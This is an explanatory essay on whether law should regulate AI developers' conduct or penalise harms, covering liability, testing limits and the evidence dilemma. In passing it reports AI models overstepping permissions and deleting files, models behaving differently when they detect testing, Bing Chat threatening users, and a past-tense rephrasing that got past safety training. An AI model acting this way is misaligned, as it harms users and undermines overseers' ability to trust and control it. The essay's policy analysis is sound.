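# Regulating AI Conduct or AI Outcomes: Whether Law Should Target Risky Steps as Well as Harms

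## Three points at which the law can act

The law of artificial intelligence (AI) governs how companies build, test, sell and use AI systems, and determines who pays when one of them hurts somebody. Legislators can use conduct rules or penalties for harm. A conduct rule is a legal duty or ban that applies to what a company does, whether or not harm follows, such as a duty to test an AI model before selling it. A penalty for harm is damages, a fine or a punishment that applies only once harm has occurred. Lawyers call law that acts before harm *ex ante* and law that acts after harm *ex post*. American law uses both approaches together for fires, food and cars, and most of the argument about AI is about how to combine them.

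### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sorted the methods of law enforcement partly by their timing in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), and returned to the idea in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). The state can step in before anyone commits a dangerous act, usually by making the act impossible. For example, it can fence a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it, or refuse a company permission to run a nuclear plant. It can also punish a dangerous act whatever the result, as when a court convicts someone who shot at another person and missed. Or it can wait until harm occurs and then impose damages or a fine.

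One of Shavell's examples is a hotel. Suppose the law requires sprinklers, an inspector finds the hotel operating without them, and the city fines the owner, though no fire has broken out. The fine is an act-based sanction, a penalty for breaking a conduct rule that applies regardless of harm. Refusing to let the hotel open until it passed inspection would have been prevention. If a fire breaks out and injured guests sue, the owner faces a penalty for harm.

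The law can act at the same three points in driving. The state could seat a police officer beside every driver to stop each bad turn, but Shavell dismisses this as absurdly expensive. Instead, a driver who speeds gets a ticket even if nobody is hurt, and a driver who speeds and hits a pedestrian also faces a lawsuit. The two may have driven in exactly the same way, and the second may have hit someone only through bad luck.

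Shavell suggests that the law uses both safety rules and lawsuits largely because the government has the information to set and enforce some rules but not others. Officials can judge fairly easily that a hotel ought to have sprinklers, and an inspector can see whether they are there. It is much harder for officials to judge how much wood a hotel may safely store in its basement, or to check every closet for oily rags, so the law mostly leaves such details to the threat of a lawsuit. But that threat does little to deter an owner who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm. Shavell admits that much of this account of existing law is conjecture, and it is more a list of considerations than a tested explanation.

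### One model from training to accident

An AI model reaches the public in steps, and the law could apply to any of them. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a general-purpose model that can write and run software. Its engineers use the model for some months before the company releases it. A software firm then builds a maintenance tool on the model and sells it to hospitals. The tool later deletes a hospital's patient records, and treatment stops for two days.

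| Stage | How the law could prevent the step | What the law could punish without any harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuse a licence to train; ban certain kinds of model | Training on forbidden data, or with poor security against theft |
| Use inside the company | Bar access to live systems until tests are complete | Running the model without the required monitoring |
| Release | Hold the model back until an examiner approves it | Releasing it untested, or publishing false test results |
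| Use by customers | Order the company to withdraw the model | Failing to report malfunctions; using the model for a forbidden purpose |
| Harmful event | Too late for this accident | Concealing the accident from the regulator |

A penalty for harm can apply only in the last row, where the hospital and its patients may sue for damages or a regulator may impose a fine that depends on the loss.

Whether the law is preventing or punishing depends on which step one considers. Shavell notes that when people act in sequence, the state may stop one act because of another, as when police disarm a man who has brandished a gun but not yet fired it. Similarly, a regulator may block a model's release because it failed a safety test.

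Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) argue in *Regulating Algorithms* that the gap between training and release gives regulators an opportunity they lack with human decision-makers. A bank's loan officers often have no complete policy that anyone could examine before they start approving loans. A trained lending model is complete before release, so an examiner can test it on invented applicants, or under a simulated recession, before the bank uses it on real applicants. The argument is convincing for lending, where the model has one job and the examiner knows what to test. It is weaker for the model in the hospital story, which customers will use in ways that no examiner anticipated. Supporters of "model-centric" governance, as *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes them, nevertheless hold that action at training and release can reduce the risks of later uses.

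Gillis and colleagues also separate the stage that a rule governs from the stage at which someone checks compliance. A regulator enforcing a ban on training with certain personal data could check compliance before training starts, as a condition of a licence; before release, using the company's documents; or once the model is in use, investigating only if the results differ sharply between racial groups. Late checks are cheaper because the regulator examines only the companies whose models have caused trouble, but by then the trouble has happened. The stages can also be hard to tell apart, since companies often try a model on a small scale, changing it as they go, before anything that could be called a release.

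### Liability with and without fault

Lawyers distinguish two main kinds of liability for accidental harm. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In a negligence claim, the hospital would have to show that the developer was careless, perhaps by releasing the model after its own testers had watched it delete files without permission. Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however careful the defendant was. The developer would pay even if it had tested the model better than anyone else in the industry, making it what Gillis and colleagues call a "de facto insurer" against the harm.

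Under either rule, the hospital must still connect its loss to the right defendant. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) identify at least four possible defendants when a general-purpose model causes damage: the developer, the source of the training data, the firm that adapted the model and the user.

Liability applies after harm, but it can change behaviour long before. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, gives the example of a wet-floor sign. A building owner who expects to pay for injuries from falls may put out signs even if no rule requires them. Supporters of liability for AI similarly hope that a developer that expects to pay for lost hospital records will look for the fault on its own. The developer also knows its model better than a regulator does.

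### Ways to write a conduct rule

The same chapter sorts rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one link in the chain of causes or the whole problem. The common types of conduct rule fall into different categories under this scheme.

A prescriptive rule requires a specific measure at one link in the chain. For the hospital's tool, such a rule might require a human to confirm every deletion. An inspector can check this easily, and a company knows when it has complied, but the rule leaves no room for a better method. Coglianese and Crum consider prescriptive rules a poor fit for general-purpose models. Developers are often surprised by what their own models can do, so a regulator has little chance of specifying the right design in advance. They object chiefly to rules about how to build and train a model, such as a list of permitted algorithms, and the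 objection is weaker against a narrow measure like the confirmation step.

A performance standard requires a measurable result, again at one link in the chain, and leaves the method to the company. For example, a regulator might require that a model delete a protected file no more than once in a fixed test of 10,000 maintenance jobs. But somebody has to choose the test, and a test for one use may miss the danger in another. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a model that takes restaurant orders. A standard for accurate orders might work well until the restaurant lets the same model answer questions about life-threatening allergies.

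A management-based rule makes a company assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. The rule prescribes a means, but one that makes managers consider the whole problem. The developer in the example would have to work out how its model might damage customers' systems, write down what it will do about it, follow that plan and revise it as new faults appear. Auditors or officials could check the plan and whether the developer follows it. Coglianese and Crum favour this type of rule for AI. In *Leashes Not Guardrails* (2025), they compare it to a dog's leash, which allows movement while someone holds the other end. Their evidence comes from other industries with varied risks, where such rules are common. They concede that a company's efforts may slacken once regulators stop paying attention, and the National Academies add that an agency may lack the expertise to tell a good plan from a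 bad one.

A single law can combine these types. It might require a company to write a risk plan, include a specified security measure in it and publish its test results.

### Two meanings of "outcome-based"

Labels in this field are used inconsistently, especially "outcome-based regulation." The National Academies group it with tort liability (the law of compensation for injuries), among rules that target the final harm. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) uses "outcomes-based" as another name for performance-based regulation, in which a company must achieve specified results by whatever method it likes. Both usages are reasonable because both kinds of law require a result, but they treat the developer very differently. If "outcome" means the loss of the hospital's records, the law imposes nothing on the developer until the records are gone. A regulator can act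 earlier if "outcome" means the score on the deletion test, fining the developer for a bad score even when no hospital has lost a record. A performance standard is therefore a conduct rule, even though it is written in terms of results.

The term "performance-based" is no more reliable. Some writers apply it to management-based rules, which require a company to write and follow a plan. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) treats this as a mislabelling because such a duty sets no level of performance. Others apply the term to broad binding principles, such as a duty to make AI safe and fair. Coglianese and Crum point out that a principle nobody can measure works much like liability, because the company learns what the principle required only when an authority judges its behaviour afterwards. It is therefore clearer to classify a rule by what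 has to happen before a company is in breach than by its label.

### Where negligence sits

Negligence is hard to classify because it depends on both harm and conduct. A developer that skips every test owes no damages if nobody is harmed. If harm does occur, the court examines the developer's conduct, and a developer that took reasonable care is not liable.

Gillis and colleagues describe the same structure in American discrimination law. If an employer's screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women, the gap prompts an inquiry, but liability depends on whether the employer had a business justification for the policy behind it. They see good reason to look back from results to the policy, because results depend partly on events outside a company's control, and a regulator who judges by results alone may punish bad luck.

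A conduct rule that officials enforce only after accidents can look almost identical to negligence liability. But officials who find a breach of the rule early can fine the company even if nobody has been hurt. Under strict liability, by contrast, it never matters how carefully the company acted. So a proposal to "regulate outcomes, not conduct" is incomplete until its author says which kind of liability it involves. If it involves negligence, judges will still have to decide, one accident at a time, what careful AI development looks like.

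### What the dispute is about

Few people in this debate want to abolish liability. Coglianese and Crum include it in their mix of tools, but they doubt it is enough on its own and warn that very strict forms could limit AI's benefits as well as its harms. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a primer for legislators, concludes that an effective system will probably combine preventing harm with responding to it. The disagreement is over which conduct rules to add to liability and how strict to make them.

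California and New York already require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These developers are roughly the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law draws the line differently. A licence that a government could refuse before training begins would be a far heavier intervention. Someone can consistently support the reporting duty and oppose the licence.

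Curl and Rozenshtein give reasons both for preventing harm and for waiting until it occurs. Prevention is worth more when the harm can't be undone or arrives too fast for a later remedy to help, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Conduct rules also put the initial cost of compliance on developers, who typically pass it on to customers, whereas under liability the victims bear the loss first and must then find the money and time to sue. But waiting for harm lets society learn what goes wrong before it writes the rule. Legislators who act earlier have to predict the harm, and because the technology has so many uses, they may forbid too much.

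## Why the harms of AI are hard to predict

The developer of a general-purpose AI model can't list most of the ways it might cause harm, as a hotel owner could for a hotel. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early explanation: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop people misusing a released model, and a model can spread quickly beyond its developer's control. Experience in 2025 and 2026 has supported much of this explanation and added further reasons.

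### Open-ended uses and fast-moving abilities

Customers use the same model for tax forms, software and medical questions, and testers cannot try every use in advance. Users also ask questions that benchmarks, the field's standard tests, leave out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions. In that study, models that had done well on benchmarks still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

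Abilities have also arrived faster than experts expected. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that humans could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1% as of March. OpenAI's models then improved within months:

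| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models from all companies | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses software to condense the record when it grows long. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 100% comes from its *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes the 70.3% figure from ARC Prize.

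Even the makers of the test expected that an AI might finish the games but would need many more moves than a person. Instead, on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

ARC-AGI-3 measures ability, not harm, and ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. But the scores show how soon a legal rule can go out of date. If a legislator had assumed in March that AI agents could not find their way around an unfamiliar system, that assumption would have been a poor one by September.

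Customers sometimes have access to an AI ability before anyone measures it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates the low July score. The official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI switched both settings to those used in its own products, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A regulator who relied on the official score would have underestimated a product that people were already using.

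### What users, other agents and attackers add

Customers can also change what a model can do by connecting it to tools. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own code, the model wrote small programs for individual games, including a maze solver and a combat solver. ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together. Harm must also depend on both. A model that can only give bad advice in a chat window can delete files once a customer connects it to a server.

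Further training can do damage that benchmarks don't detect. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A firm might easily train a model this way just to please its customers.

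There is less evidence on harm from interactions between AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The main reason to expect surprises is the number of combinations. Fifty agents make 1,225 possible pairs, and a developer who tests its own agent alone tests none of them. Suppose the hospital's maintenance tool deletes old files to free up space, and another vendor's backup agent overwrites its archive with whatever is on the disk that night. Together they destroy the only good copy of the records, even though each agent does its job.

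Attackers deliberately look for failures. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense, and that safeguards can fail in languages that were uncommon in the training data. Developers can close each gap once they know about it, but attackers then try something else. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that malicious actors, some associated with states, are already using AI tools in cyber operations.

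Finally, some harms are rare but very large. Several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The concern was reasonable even though no attack involving such help had happened, but the companies therefore had no record from which to calculate how likely one was.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

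A simple calculation shows how little a clean record can say about rare failures. Suppose that a model fails in a share *p* of its uses, and that the tests are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the result of another. The chance of *n* clean tests in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

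(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*. Drug researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use when a suspected side effect never appears in a trial.

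With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. In a billion uses, that rate would mean 300,000 failures. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, so a popular model could reach a billion uses quickly. The bound is a ceiling, so the true rate may be lower, even zero. But a tester would need about three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses.

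The uncertainty is greater with small samples. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials, but the full equation shows that nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 28%.

The rule also helps in judging published results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI designed the test in light of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the finished product, overstepped in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. This is a large improvement, but how reassuring the zero is depends on the number of runs. If there were no failures in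 100 runs, the rule would put the ceiling on the failure rate at 3%, and if there were none in 10,000, at 0.03%.

Whether a test finds harm also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask, when a drug trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how long they followed the patients. If a test of an AI tool recorded only whether a maintenance job finished, a run would count as clean even if the tool had wiped a backup along the way.

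All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, but often neither is true. A tester might write 100 scenarios and reword each of them 100 times. If all the versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the ceiling rises to 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses. Models may also have been trained on material similar to the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used their number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. Some models even detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

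Failures in real use are not independent either. Many products in different industries run on the same few models, so one fault can affect all of them. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can post it online, and a one-in-a-million failure may become routine within days. The 300,000 failures could therefore happen in one afternoon instead of being spread over the year. If every hospital in a city lost its records at once, none could take the others' patients.

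### How uncertainty weakens both kinds of law

A developer that faces damages will weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it expects to pay for. If a harm has not occurred to anyone at the company, it counts for nothing in that calculation, however large the eventual bill. (Under negligence, the developer may not even owe the bill, since courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable.)

Insurers might in principle price AI risks, but Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that insurance works by classifying risks, pooling them and estimating how likely they are. For some AI harms, nobody can state the odds, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Insurers have begun to pilot cover for losses from chatbot errors, where the victim and the size of the loss are fairly easy to identify, but a premium for an unprecedented catastrophe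 would be close to guesswork.

Legislators are no better at predicting harms, and they have to write their guesses into law. Some AI rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer. This makes a training threshold a less reliable guide to what the model can do. A narrow safety rule can also miss the harm it was meant to prevent. A law requiring a human to confirm every deletion would not have helped the hospital if the tool had overwritten the records with blanks.

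Tran concludes that the law should focus more on what happens after harm, because no list of risks drawn up in advance can be complete. This is a good argument for having some way to compensate victims, but a much weaker one for expecting liability to prevent the harm, since developers' lists of risks are incomplete too. Even compensation is doubtful when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

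Conduct rules also differ in how much foresight they require. A prescriptive rule works only if its author roughly predicted the danger. A duty to monitor a released model and be able to shut it down requires much less prediction, and would have been useful in most of the cases above. So uncertainty is a stronger objection to detailed rules than to conduct rules in general. However, a company can meet the more general duties on paper without meeting them in practice.

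### What nobody knows and what only the company knows

Legislators may be uncertain about a danger that someone else understands well. Suppose an AI model deletes a hospital's files without permission. If the developer's testers had already seen the model do this, the developer could have predicted the loss, though outsiders could not. If the model had never done it before being used with the hospital's unusual software, nobody could have predicted the loss.

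Bengio and colleagues distinguish gaps in scientific understanding from companies' failure to share what they know. Developers can't always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and researchers often can't trace why a given input leads to a given output. No one can yet offer the quantified safety assurances that are normal in older safety-critical industries. Companies also mostly keep to themselves what data they trained on, what safety problems came up, and how the model did on internal tests. The leading companies have more capable models in-house than the public can use. Outsiders can't replicate this work, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and at recent growth rates the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027.

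Liability works better when only the company knows about a risk than when nobody does. A developer that knows about a fault can estimate the damages it might owe and fix the fault without telling the government anything. But the threat of a lawsuit also discourages companies from putting such knowledge in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible danger in a design can later help the other side in court. They argue that companies will tend to suppress such records unless the law requires them.

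A disclosure rule can give the state only what the company already knows. New knowledge has to come from running experiments or studying accidents, and the company is usually in the best position to do both. Once a developer is required to test for a danger, it learns things nobody knew before, and the state can then ask for what it found.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice legislators face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but if legislators wait for conclusive evidence, the damage may come first. Even after that evidence is available, a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. By comparison, the best score on the standard setup of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months.

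*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the history of the internet to argue for acting early, since the internet's first technical decisions persisted even as risks emerged. The report concludes that safety should be part of the early design and that policy can draw on prediction as well as on observed harm. But early laws also persist, including mistaken ones.

Casper and colleagues collect the arguments of politicians, investors and academics who would rather wait to regulate, in order to answer them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science." Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators first to establish AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers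 at Princeton, argue that probabilities for the risk from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in every area, are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies.

A mistaken ban harms the people who never get a useful product, and that harm is hard to see. But the lack of past data makes an estimate of low risk as hard to calibrate as an estimate of high risk.

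Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process policies, including registering advanced models with the government, assessing their risks, documenting security and protecting whistleblowers.

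One argument is that the existing evidence is lopsided, because companies decide what to publish and some effects are much easier to measure than others. Anyone who waits for evidence therefore depends on the regulated companies to volunteer it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched it but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong.

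Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics and complain that five of Bommasani's co-authors had undisclosed ties to industry. These are reasons to read the calls carefully, but they don't show that the calls are wrong. Casper and colleagues also play down the burden of their own list. They say that process rules are usually far lighter than substantive ones and that the leading developers have already promised the most burdensome items. That is plausible for registration, which is mostly a form. An independent assessment of a frontier model takes much more work, especially for a company that made no such promise. Casper and colleagues also address the objection that reports will lead to stricter rules later. They answer that this would happen only if people found the information persuasive, which seems right.

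The two camps' positions are closer than they sound. Bommasani and his co-authors also want a registry, evaluations, monitoring and incident reporting, but do not say what role regulators should play. Much of the disagreement is about whether the government should require companies to supply evidence or let them volunteer it.

California has since passed a law, SB 53 (2025), under which companies design their own safety practices but must disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies have powers to check. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, describes the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma. Singer and colleagues add that some formerly hypothetical risks are now documented, including models finding and exploiting unknown software vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to external databases.

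The danger of AI cyberattacks is no longer only a forecast. Biological weapons are a harder case for both camps. Reports can provide a useful record of frequent failures that do limited damage, but a legislator who wants to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened will have to rely on tests, near misses and forecasts.

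## Making developers pay for harm

If the hospital sued the developer whose model deleted its patient records, its lawyers would probably claim negligence. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil described negligence as the only path to liability clearly open under American law. To win, the lawyers would have to prove that the developer owed the hospital a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, that the loss was foreseeable, and that courts award damages for losses of that kind.

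### A negligence claim step by step

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others. Someone who creates a physical danger generally owes this duty to anyone it might foreseeably hurt. But courts seldom require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, and many of the harms people fear from AI involve a criminal user. Contracts also complicate the hospital's case, because the software firm that sold it the tool may have accepted responsibility for the model's faults in its own contract with the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, complains that frontier developers push liability onto smaller firms in this way, even though they can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

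To prove breach, the hospital must show that the developer took less than reasonable care. Weil expects courts to treat this question narrowly. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, a court would probably examine whether an AI developer had carried out the usual safety training and tests, not whether it should have released such a model at all. A developer that followed standard practice would then escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to work.

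Weil may be too pessimistic here, because courts can find a whole industry careless. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although the industry had not generally adopted them.

The hospital must next prove that it would have kept its records if the developer had been careful, but the developer holds most of the evidence. *Liability Rules and Standards*, a chapter of a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that people harmed by an AI system may struggle even to recognise that the system was responsible. Several parties contributed to the hospital's loss. The developer trained the model, the software firm gave it permission to delete files, and the hospital may have kept no separate backup. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, has recommended that Congress make such parties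 jointly and severally liable. The hospital could then collect the full sum from either company and leave the two to divide the bill.

A further difficulty is that AI safeguards often work only some of the time. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that the developer's carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose a developer left out a safeguard that would have stopped 40% of deletions of hospital records. No hospital can show that the safeguard would probably have saved its records, so the developer pays for none of the losses, including the 40% that the safeguard would have prevented. If the safeguard would have stopped 60%, the developer may have to pay for all of them. Some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result by awarding damages for a lost chance, but mainly in medical cases.

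Harm can be legally foreseeable even when an AI model surprises its own makers, because courts usually consider whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Once testers have seen the model delete files, a loss of data at the hospital is foreseeable, whatever set it off. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common assumption that AI's unpredictability defeats proof of causation. The argument seems right for familiar harms that arise in unfamiliar ways. Foreseeability is a real obstacle when the kind of harm is new, or when a user deliberately misuses the model, because a later crime can break the legal link between carelessness and harm. The crime does not break that link if the risk of that very crime was what made the conduct careless.

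The last step is damages. American courts usually refuse to award negligence damages to strangers for purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. One reason is that a single mistake could otherwise produce an unlimited number of claims. Patients who got worse during the two days without treatment would have the strongest claims. The hospital's claim for income lost from cancelled operations would be weaker, and courts have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. Many AI failures will cost people money without causing physical harm, for example when an agent makes a bad trade or an outage closes a thousand online shops.

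### Chatbots in court

A claimant can avoid having to prove carelessness by arguing that the AI system is a defective product. Megan Garcia did so when she sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the product claim to proceed, but only so far as it concerned the app's design, such as a lack of age checks, and not the ideas in the conversations. A presentation from George Mason University (2026) concludes from the case that a chatbot may count as a product and not merely as a service or a form of expression.

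This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to assume that the claimant's allegations are true. The judge let the claim proceed without deciding whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided either question.

The boundary between design and content is also at issue in lawsuits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it sought the dismissal of three suits on further grounds, arguing that a chatbot's maker isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information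 and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The 2025 ruling does not bind another trial judge, so OpenAI can contest the point again. Its argument about factual information is strong if the gunman learned only what he could have found in a library. It would be much weaker if he described an attack in the conversations, because the company's own system would then have received the warning.

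Claimants in chatbot cases do have one advantage, because the conversations are on record. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, filed three more negligence suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. The boy's father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. A claimant can use such records to prove what a chatbot wrote, but must also prove what would have happened without it, which the records can't establish.

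### The case for relying on liability

Despite these obstacles, some scholars want liability to be the main way of governing AI. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) defends this view against Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on many state AI laws. Frazier thinks it is too early to rely on liability, because norms about AI are still forming and judges and state governments lack technical expertise. Weil replies that government's lack of expertise is a reason to prefer liability, because liability makes use of what the companies know.

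The developer decides which precautions to take. A developer that expects to pay for lost records might find that keeping a hidden copy of every file for 30 days costs less than having a human confirm each deletion, and also protects against overwriting. It can adopt this measure without asking anyone and replace it when a better one appears. Under a prescriptive rule, a company has little reason to do more than the rule requires. Weil similarly argues that prior approval gives a company little reason to keep improving safety once it has permission.

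Liability also adjusts to the harm. A developer risks small claims when its model writes restaurant menus and large ones when the same model is used in a hospital, without any official having to sort uses by risk. Liability matters most when the harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. The developer already has some reason to protect customers, who can switch to a competitor if they lose files, but it has no such reason to protect a stranger whose identity its AI agent steals.

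Weil's most distinctive argument is that legislators can support liability without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A legislator who believes that advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe and one who considers this a fantasy will never agree on a testing regime, because it imposes costs on companies immediately. But both could vote for a liability rule, because the sceptic should expect it to cost companies almost nothing.

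This argument is more convincing about passing laws than about preventing harm. Liability leaves companies to disagree about the risk, and each developer acts on its own estimate. If ten companies could build the same risky model, the most optimistic of them will probably build it first.

Opponents also object that heavy liability would slow useful innovation. Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers and their customers can afford to pay for its harms, as they would for pollution. That is convincing when a product's price reflects most of its value. But a developer who gives a model away, or whose model helps scientists cure a disease, may have to pay for all the harm while receiving only a small part of the benefit. Such a developer may hold back a model that would do more good than harm.

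Weil concedes several limits. Companies will spend too little on safety research even if they must pay for harm, because their competitors share the benefits. Nobody can sue over diffuse harms such as election interference. If one laboratory publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and a rival then rushes out a dangerous product, the victims can't realistically sue the first laboratory. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and a foreign developer may have no assets a court can reach.

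### Liability without fault

Much of the debate among supporters is about whether the developer should pay only when it was careless. The claimant's task differs sharply between the main kinds of liability:

| The claimant must show | Negligence | Liability for a defective product | Strict liability for a dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the developer or model | The developer took too little care | The model was defective | Nothing about care or defects |
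| About the cause | The lack of care caused the loss | The defect caused the loss | The activity caused the loss |
| About the kind of harm | It was foreseeable | It arose from a foreseeable use | It is the kind that makes the activity dangerous |

American courts often judge a product's design by whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, so a claim about a defect can come close to a negligence claim in practice. Strict liability removes the inquiry into the developer's choices altogether. The Future of Life Institute defends it by arguing that victims can't prove faults hidden inside a laboratory. That is a sound argument about proving carelessness, but a hospital suing under strict liability would still have to prove that the model caused its loss.

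Strict liability is attractive mainly because it influences decisions that courts rarely examine in a negligence case. Suppose that postponing a release by a month would cost the developer $3 million in profit and reduce the expected harm to outsiders by $5 million. If a court will look only at whether the developer ran the standard tests, a developer that ran them can release at once and owe nothing. Under strict liability, waiting would save it an expected $5 million in damages, so it would wait, provided that victims would sue and it could pay them.

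In 2024 Anthropic took the opposite position in a letter about California's SB 1047. It proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the disaster. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough, since nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced models reliably safe. In some cases the right precaution is to keep the model off the market, and a developer that can escape liability by following best practice has too little reason to hold the model back.

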